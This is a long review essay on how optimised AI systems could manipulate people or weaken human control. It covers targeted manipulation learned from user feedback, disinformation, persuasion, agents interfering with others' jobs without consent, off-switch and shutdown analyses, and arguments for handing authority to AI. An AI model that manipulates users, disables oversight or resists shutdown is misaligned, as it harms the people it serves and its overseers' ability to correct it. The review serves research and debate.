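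Arithmetic explains the targeting. Suppose encouraging a bad habit earns one point with a vulnerable user and loses one with anyone else. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, encouraging everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per user, so training discourages it. Encouraging only the vulnerable gains an average of 0.02, so training favours using any clue that identifies them. In the main experiment the clue was a background note implying that the user was gullible, but the model also learned to target users when the notes differed in other ways.

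The obvious remedies worked poorly. When three-quarters of the training data came from safety datasets, the model did better on standard safety tests, but its harmful behaviour did not fall much. Williams and Carroll also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

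Most of this exploited wishes that the simulated users already had. The advice task came closer to changing people, because the users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, and the model learned to push them towards it. Williams and Carroll concede that this set-up was unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The experiments therefore don't test the prediction that long-term planners will invest in changing people.

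Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the models on the winning versions. They instructed the models to stay truthful. After training, Qwen beat its original version in 57.5 per cent of social media contests, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent.

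El and Zou report that rise as 188.6 per cent, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than the rates do. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Their headline result for elections pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation from a different model, Qwen. The general pattern still holds, because bad behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour they measured.

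They also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of that model's pitches containing misleading claims had risen only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about one more in every 300, so most of the improvement was probably honest salesmanship. The simulated audience's tastes stayed the same throughout, so the results are evidence that optimising for approval can encourage deception, but not that it changes what people want.

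### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

People often click on things they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users about ten tweets the platform's ranking algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Readers also felt worse about that side afterwards. Yet they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

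This is Goodhart's law applied to clicks, and it can happen without anyone's tastes changing. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, users saw less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with their existing views.

Researchers have to alter people's feeds for weeks or months to find lasting changes. During the 2020 US election, one team moved Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University. The team detected no effect on their political attitudes.

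Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why switching an algorithm off might do so little. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Moving the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

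The experiment shows that a feed can have lasting effects, but the shift was small. If opinions follow a bell curve, 0.12 standard deviations moves someone from the middle past about 5 per cent of other people. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties. The experiment also does not show that the change in views helped X's algorithm meet its objective. Engagement rose, but the political shift may have been a side effect of showing people more engaging posts. The feed in the worked example, by contrast, changes its user because doing so helps it meet its objective.

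The largest test of alternatives also found small effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative rankings promoted news or less divisive content. On average, they reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. Hostility has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

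Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Users spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a platform need not lose its audience by making its feed less divisive. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people who write posts would adapt to it and it would also reach phones, which the extension could not. Critics who think fears about feeds are exaggerated can fairly cite all these experiments, but none tested a system that models one person closely and plans over months to change them.

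### Political persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can answer a person's particular doubts, which a feed cannot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

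One part of the study optimised people's reactions directly. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised a small open model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although the score did not reward falsehood.

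Hackenburg and colleagues found that the best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims in the conversation. The models became less accurate as they made more claims. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But when they told one model to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive, so falsehood did not seem to be what persuaded people. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. This small effect doesn't contradict Williams and Carroll's finding about targeting, because their model used what it knew about users to decide whom it could safely mislead, not to phrase a better argument.

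Newer systems can also beat skilled human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters who included four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive.

The main doubt, which the researchers themselves raise, is how many people would choose to sit through long, fact-heavy political arguments with a machine. Hackenburg's participants were paid volunteers who talked for nine minutes on average. Changing someone's view of a policy by giving reasons, most of them accurate, is also very different from controlling them. The results are more relevant to whether a system could manipulate people if its objective rewarded that. On this they are fairly worrying, since even a small model became a good persuader once it was scored on people's opinions.

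### Dependence in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in people's ordinary use of Claude. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to believe false things about reality, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their own values. This is a narrower sense of "disempowerment" than loss of influence over society.

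Severe distortions of reality, such as Claude confirming a delusion, were rare, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users had visibly come to harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations they had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent they had done something out of keeping with their values, such as sending a message Claude drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret something seldom come back to tell the chatbot. At 100 million conversations a day, there would be about 76,000 severe distortions of reality daily.

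Users usually started these exchanges. They asked Claude who was right in a quarrel, what to text a partner or whether their suspicions were true, then accepted the answer and came back for more. Sharma and colleagues do not count all reliance as harm. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they use satellite navigation has lost a skill, but they can still go where they want.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up from users than usual. A preference model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes chose the more disempowering reply. Williams and Carroll had to assume that some users would reward harmful answers, and the users' ratings are evidence that some real users do. Ratings given as soon as a conversation ends cannot reflect any regret that users feel later.

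That does not show that training on approval caused the problem. The risks became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Some users may simply want to be told what to do. If so, a system that refused would be overriding their preferences to protect them.

### Telling manipulation from teaching

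Parents, teachers, therapists and advertisers all change what people want, so a rule against changing preferences would forbid much that people value. Numerical ratings alone don't show which changes are acceptable. Suppose a pupil would rate ten weeks of playing pop songs at 6 a week. A piano teacher instead sets three weeks of scales, which the pupil rates at 2, and then seven weeks of Bach, which the pupil comes to rate at 9 but would originally have rated at 1. These numbers are the same as the feed's, yet most people would thank the teacher. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the figures can make the same influence look sinister or kind.

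Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets. They describe preferences as layered, with passing wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and lasting values that can conflict. Someone may want to keep scrolling, plan to be asleep by eleven and think of themselves as a reader of novels. Preferences also change with age and circumstance, and people partly construct them as they act. The wording of a survey question can also alter the preference it is meant to measure.

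On this view, designers should govern how a system influences people's preferences over time. Kanwal and Tran want the changes to be coherent, based on accurate beliefs, free from manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection, and to leave people more capable of running their own lives. They cite education and public health as areas where societies already shape preferences on purpose and mostly approve of it.

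Approval on reflection is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because manipulation can produce that approval too. In the feed example, the changed user prefers the new feed by 69 to 30. A better test might be whether people would still accept the change if they knew how the system had brought it about and what it stood to gain. The piano teacher can explain the purpose of the scales, and the pupil can stop going to lessons. The feed would probably lose some of its effect if the user were told that the three days were meant to make them easier to please. But if Bob had changed enough, he might hear the full explanation and still not mind, so the test works best before the change has gone far.

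Someone also has to decide which influences are acceptable. A company that shaped millions of people's tastes towards what it sincerely considered healthy would dominate them in the republican sense, even if every change were for the better, because they could neither see its power clearly nor take it away.

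## Whether people could be subordinated even if every system does as it is told

A company could use perfectly obedient AI systems to shape its customers' tastes for their own good. Even if no system has a bad goal, competition between obedient systems could leave people with no influence over their societies, or a single obedient system could govern people well but leave them unable to remove it.

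### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case for the worry about competition. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the institutions cannot run without people. Firms have to pay workers, who then spend their wages on what they like. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

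Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this unplanned influence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A simple example shows how it could disappear. Suppose a government cares only about output and divides 100 units of electricity between industry, *m*, and households, *f*. Output is proportional to *m* × *f*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* measures how much production depends on people who are warm, fed and educated. Output is highest when households get 100*k*/(1 + *k*) units, which is 50 units if *k* is 1, about 9 if it is 0.1, and nothing if it is 0. The government's objective is the same in all three cases, and every system that carries it out could be working correctly.

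### How AI could remove the need

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may compete with people at nearly every cognitive task, which would leave them little to move on to. Developers can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, and the system works without rest. Employers who use AI also avoid the minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions that human staff require. Once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

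People could lose control of business decisions even if no manager wants that to happen. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One has people check every major decision and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years the second firm is four times as large as the first, and the share of their combined business that people check has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent.

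People might still get richer. If workers earn 60 of an economy's 100 units of income, and the economy grows tenfold while their share falls to 12 per cent, they end up with 120 units, twice as much as before, but a fifth of their former influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks wealthy. That could happen if the workers' share fell to 1 per cent, or if AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Owning shares or receiving a state income could protect people from poverty, though the state could stop paying.

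The argument about culture has the same structure. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can write, select and pass on material themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile character in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it was a cultural pattern that machines could easily reproduce.

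States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to be more responsive. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, which invested in public education under autocratic governments and became democracies after about two generations. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

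Finally, losses in one area can cause losses in another. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on influencing laws and public opinion, which helps them to replace more workers. Suppose an initial shock reduces people's economic influence by 10 points, and each point of economic or political influence they lose causes a loss of *b* points in the other. Their total economic loss is 10/(1 − *b*²). If *b* is 0.5, that is about 13 points, so the feedback adds little. At 0.9 it is about 53, and at 1 or above the losses continue until nothing is left. The mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe are plausible, but they would cause a permanent loss of influence only if the links were strong.

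### Corporations and other objections

A comparison in Grace's 2022 essay on the case for AI risk is also relevant to this argument. She replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the usual case. Corporations can do far more than any individual, and they pursue profit, which is not quite what people want. By the same reasoning, they should be on course to ruin the future, yet most people regard them as a source of serious but bearable problems. A defender could answer that corporations are made of people, or are too weak or disorganised to do worse. Grace replies that the case for AI risk must then include this difference and show that it matters.

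*Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that people can live with corporations, because corporations need staff and customers. A better test of its theory is how corporations treat people they don't need, such as villagers downstream of a chemical works who neither work there nor buy its products. Firms have often polluted such rivers until governments stopped them. The pollution supports Kulveit and colleagues' view of the incentives, and the governments' intervention supports Grace. It remains disputed whether governments would still step in if they no longer needed the villagers either.

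States that live on oil revenue are the closest precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens, and some give them little say. Norway remains a democracy, but it was one long before it found large oilfields in 1969. Established institutions can therefore outlast some of the pressures that helped create them, though even Norway still depends on its people's work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful because people who were losing their jobs and political influence could strike, vote for bans or block the construction of data centres, and AI companies would need electricity and chips throughout. But a backlash in one country would not stop the process if other countries went ahead. The critique therefore makes a smooth decline seem less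 likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict.

A different objection is that people have no control to lose. Hanania (2026), in *Humans Were Never in Control*, tells critics of an AI-run future to stop demanding the impossible. He was answering the journalist Kelsey Piper, who worried that most people might have little to look forward to even in a future of enormous wealth. No voter or worker directs the world economy today, but *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns influence, which people can have without control. Nurses cannot set health policy, for example, yet a hospital has to take notice if they walk out.

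### Loyal agents and a worse result for the group

Perhaps people would keep their influence if each had a loyal AI agent to warn them and defend their interests. They would still have to act on the warnings, and their agents would have to work together. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well agents work together in 77 scenarios where several people wanted different things from one shared resource. They compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents that each served one person and could message the others.

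In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted computing jobs run overnight on a budget too small to run every job. In another, programmers wanted their changes merged into shared software before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else's. The figures for the first two settings are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

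| Setting and model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software changes, Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software changes, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic, Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

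The agents often failed by doing too little. As the budget teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models did too much, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run without the consent of those people's agents. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this kind of interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, although the people whose jobs were stopped had not agreed to it.

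Using similar models for everyone can cause a different failure. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, most agents took the same road, leaving the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people took the quieter road and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. If those agents had been driving real passengers, the people who delegated the choice would have had longer journeys than those who chose for themselves.

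Both studies show that loyal service to individuals does not always produce a good result for all of them. They don't show people losing influence over their society, and the failures in *Worse Together* were often easy to correct. Adding a lead agent that could only advise improved the budget teams' results at every team size. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, well above the single agent's 84. Shared rules can therefore replace a central authority, at least where somebody outside the group can write them and everyone's agent follows them. Countries and rival companies have no such outsider, which makes it tempting to put one good system in charge of everything.

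### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose book *Republicanism* (1997) did much to revive the republican idea of freedom, asks readers to imagine a slave with a kindly master who never beats him or gives him an order. Pettit argues that the slave is unfree even though nobody interferes with him, because he can do as he likes only as long as the master lets him. Freedom, on this view, requires more than the absence of interference. The slave still has reason to watch the master's moods and flatter him, even if the master never asks for it.

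Pettit also holds that interference does not always dominate. In a later example, a drinker gives a friend the key to their drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the drinker asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend is interfering, but on terms the drinker set. Likewise, a law can restrict people without dominating them if they share control over it on equal terms.

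Suppose a system could measure human welfare perfectly and had the power to run a country to promote it. Step 1 of the optimisation argument would be false, because the objective would omit nothing that affects how well people's lives go. On Pettit's account, the system would still dominate people if they couldn't overrule it. One objection is that a system with a fixed objective is more like the weather than a master, because it can't have a change of heart. Pettit's theory concerns agents, not natural forces, so whether the system dominates people depends partly on whether it counts as an agent. But if its builders can change the objective, they certainly hold uncontrolled power over everyone else.

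The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects to Pettit's view with the case of a gentle giant, who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours but would much rather live quietly in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant's presence hardly makes the neighbours less free, because only the probability of interference matters and his is so low. But if nobody can ever remove the giant, a 1 per cent chance each year that he turns on his neighbours becomes a 63 per cent chance within a century. With an AI system, people would also have to estimate that chance from how it behaved before it had full power.

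Including self-government in the objective does not give people control. Suppose a system's objective values a town's freedom to choose its own plan at 10 points of welfare, but the system predicts that its plan would produce 12 points more than the town's. The system overrules the town, which is the right choice by its measure. People have control only if their decision stands even when the system rates another plan higher, and in this case that would leave them 2 points worse off by the same measure. Republican theorists think this protection is worth such losses. It also matters who can overrule the system, since a single official with the only off switch would be a new master.

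### How obedience could wear away agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) raise a similar worry with a different argument in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. Many alignment researchers define a safe system as one that does what people intend. Mitelut and colleagues argue that such systems tend to reduce people's agency, meaning their ability to control their present and future goals. Continuing to help people choose is enough to have this effect, even if the system does not seek power, because its advice affects what they intend next and which options they still consider.

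The simulations modelled truthful, non-coercive systems that recommend actions, using temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an estimate part of the way towards each new result. Chance alone could produce a bias, which later interactions amplified. For example, suppose an assistant estimates that its user would enjoy football and choir equally, at 5 points an evening. One dull choir practice is worth only 3, so the assistant lowers its estimate for choir halfway, to 4, and recommends football from then on. The user follows the advice, so the assistant gets no new results from choir that could show the practice was unusual. After ten years the user has no friends in the choir and has forgotten how to read music. The assistant could avoid this mistake by occasionally suggesting choir again, but a designer would have to anticipate the problem and build that in.

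In other simulations, a system could change people's goals drastically even when it had only a tenth or a hundredth of the influence of other sources. This is plausible if the other influences are haphazard. If an assistant moves someone 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards a new goal each day and nothing pulls them back, they will have covered 97 per cent of the distance after a year. But if friends and family pull them 10 per cent of the way back each day, the person never gets past 9 per cent.

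Mitelut and colleagues argue that even if people want to keep their agency, a system that does what they intend could fail to protect it, because people can willingly give up options they will later need. They want developers to penalise loss of agency separately, whatever people intend. They also think AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether agency is at risk, because people won't be able to foresee the effects of what such systems do. This would do little to reassure Pettit, because people might keep many options, but only because a machine had decided that they should.

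### The dispute over handover

In November 2026 leaders of rival AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give a superintelligent system this kind of authority. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority and in many cases should. Their supporters argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Likewise, if AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to let it do so would mean more deaths.

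The blogger Scott Alexander defended a much larger transfer of power in an essay called *Against Against Handover*. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the version he seems to favour. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He asks why they shouldn't just tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit. His case is hard to dismiss because it assumes full alignment. Any narrower instruction would then replace the system's judgement with a worse one, and if self-government is essential to a good life, the system would leave people to govern themselves.

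Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, doubts anyone could establish that a system was so benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Alexander's condition, that "we" are satisfied, does not specify who "we" are. If a few hundred people at one company made that judgement, they would be choosing a ruler for eight billion others.

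Jack Despain Zhou (2026) rejects the premise that every system could do as it is told. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, he argues that full alignment is impossible because there is no single will for a system to align with. Every person, group and AI is a coalition of conflicting wills, and no settlement can satisfy all of them. A permanent peace therefore has permanent losers, who are right to reject it. Zhou also thinks that anyone who takes absolute power will put their own interests first, whatever they say. He writes that the machine might read such protests and hand control back, but he would prefer that nobody had the chance to give control away.

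A standard puzzle about voting supports part of this argument. Suppose a third of people rank three futures A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Whichever future a ruler picks, two-thirds of people prefer the same alternative. A more intelligent ruler could not remove this conflict, because it exists even when the ruler knows exactly what everyone wants. In a democracy the losers can try again at the next election, whereas under a permanent ruler they depend on its willingness to reconsider. The puzzle shows that any definition of "fully aligned" needs a rule for settling disagreements, and that somebody has to choose the rule. It doesn't show that every ruler would be bad, since some futures may be much better than others for nearly everyone.

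Zhou's argument helps less in deciding what to do instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, complains that opponents have no stable alternative. The proposals he has seen either involve something worse or would not last, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI at all. Someone who accepts both arguments has a case for stopping, which no company leader in the dispute was proposing.

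OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he wants people "to have the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Both are stating a position more than arguing for it, but there is a good argument for keeping control. People can correct a mistake about whether a system is aligned only if they keep control. Even someone who thought a system was 95 per cent likely to be benevolent could reasonably refuse to make its authority permanent. Waiting also does harm, because people may die of diseases that the system could have cured, and Altman and Wang would need to say how much of that harm they accept.

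Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted a handover "absurd". He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between letting AI govern people and letting it do particular jobs. This answers the comparison with self-driving cars, because a society can let software do the driving and still vote on whether to allow it. In Pettit's terms, such software need not dominate anyone as long as people can withdraw its permission. Before the dispute, Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

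Some critics do not believe Amodei's denial that he supports AI handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In a 2024 essay, for instance, Amodei suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in humans. He presented this as one possible economy, and said the systems' judgements might derive from human values. Even so, people in that economy would have reason to stay in the AI systems' favour, as a slave has reason to stay in a master's. Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

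Both sides also have commercial reasons for what they say. Altman and Wang compete with Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei accused rival chief executives of dealing in slogans and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman endorsed this criticism.

The distinction between governing and doing jobs is hardest to maintain under competition. A country could vote on every job it gave to AI and still end up like the town that handed over its heating, power grid and budget, unable to take any of them back. An OpenAI employee known as roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, writes that opposing handover is easy in principle, but that the organisations that bet on machines have done best for decades. Whatever their original goals, he argues, they end up handing more of themselves over to machines. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes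 to keep people in charge by using AI to monitor other AI and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. By Mowshowitz's account, even that plan needs a limit on the speed of AI progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

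## Designs that limit how far a system optimises

Barak's plan depends on limiting the pace of a whole industry, while other researchers would limit how far each system optimises. They accept that maximising a fixed objective is dangerous, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies suggests, but they see no reason engineers must build systems that do it. If one of their designs works, a system could have a flawed objective and still leave people in charge.

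### Quantilisers

A maximiser picks the plan with the highest score. A quantiliser starts with the plans that an ordinary agent, such as a competent human, might choose, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of them, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

Suppose 1 ordinary plan in 1,000 is disastrous and *q* is 10 per cent. The quantiliser keeps 100 plans in every 1,000. Even if the disastrous plan is among them, the quantiliser has only a 1 per cent chance of choosing it, whereas a maximiser would always choose it if it scored highest. A quantiliser makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, so expected harm is at most 1/*q* times as great, whatever the objective leaves out. Almost no human researcher would give everyone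 in the world tumours to test a drug, so a quantiliser that imitated researchers would almost never do so.

Optimising less can even give better results. Take the earlier example of a proxy that gives its highest score to a rare bad answer:

| Share of answers kept, *q* | Chance of the bad answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary behaviour) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
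| 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary behaviour it starts from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. Quantilising protects people much better from strange plans than from familiar bad ones, which matters for domination because coercion is a common human strategy. If one manager in ten bullies the staff, and bullying raises measured output, a quantiliser with *q* at 10 per cent could bully them every time without breaking its guarantee.

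Small risks also add up over many decisions, as the yearly risk from Kramer's gentle giant does. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, pointed out that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good a plan can do beyond what the objective measures. If 99 plans in 100 each do 1 unit of unmeasured harm and the last does 99 units of unmeasured good, ordinary behaviour does no net harm on average, but a quantiliser that happens to discard the good plan does harm every time. If the harms and benefits were a million times larger, the quantiliser's loss would be too, though ordinary behaviour would still average zero.

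Carey also tested quantilisers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, giving each task a faulty reward. A one-legged robot, for example, earned reward for leaning forward, when the real aim was to move forward without falling. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the fault in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better on the real aim. But quantilisers clearly beat simple imitation of the human demonstrations only with the one-legged robot, when they copied the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

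### The off-switch game

Russell recommends a different approach, which is to make the system unsure of its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which he co-wrote, analyses when such a system would let people switch it off. The robot in the paper aims to benefit a person but does not know exactly what that person wants. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, turn itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or press the switch.

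Suppose the plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20, while switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot gains 4 by keeping its off switch working, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

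The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the plan is good. If it is 99 per cent sure, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. If it is certain, waiting gains nothing.

The robot's incentive to defer also shrinks if people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting in the original example is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the robot stops deferring once the person errs more than a third of the time. A robot that is 99 per cent sure stops deferring once the person errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the same calculation would let a very confident system stop deferring even to adults who rarely make mistakes.

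A robot needs some uncertainty about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch. But designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces the value a robot produces, and reduces it faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

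Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Waiting for the person's decision is worth 6.8 if the person errs 10 per cent of the time, but disabling the switch first would be worth 7.4 if the robot could then study people's messages and records and err only 5 per cent of the time. Clark concludes that deference depends on what else the system can find out, as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

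*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result also assumes a robot that is already trying to serve human interests, which is itself an unsolved problem. Even if a robot met every condition, people would keep the off switch only as long as the robot rated their judgement highly enough, and Pettit would hardly call that control.

### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues called a system "corrigible" if it lets its programmers change it or turn it off, does not deceive them, and repairs any of its safety measures that break. They could not find a utility function that met all their requirements. Their best attempt was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and turning itself off.

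The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved a theorem that helps to explain the difficulty. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out its six assumptions, including that the agent has consistent preferences and cares about interfering with its shutdown button only because of the consequences. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed. If the agent expects a better outcome from being shut down, it will press the button itself.

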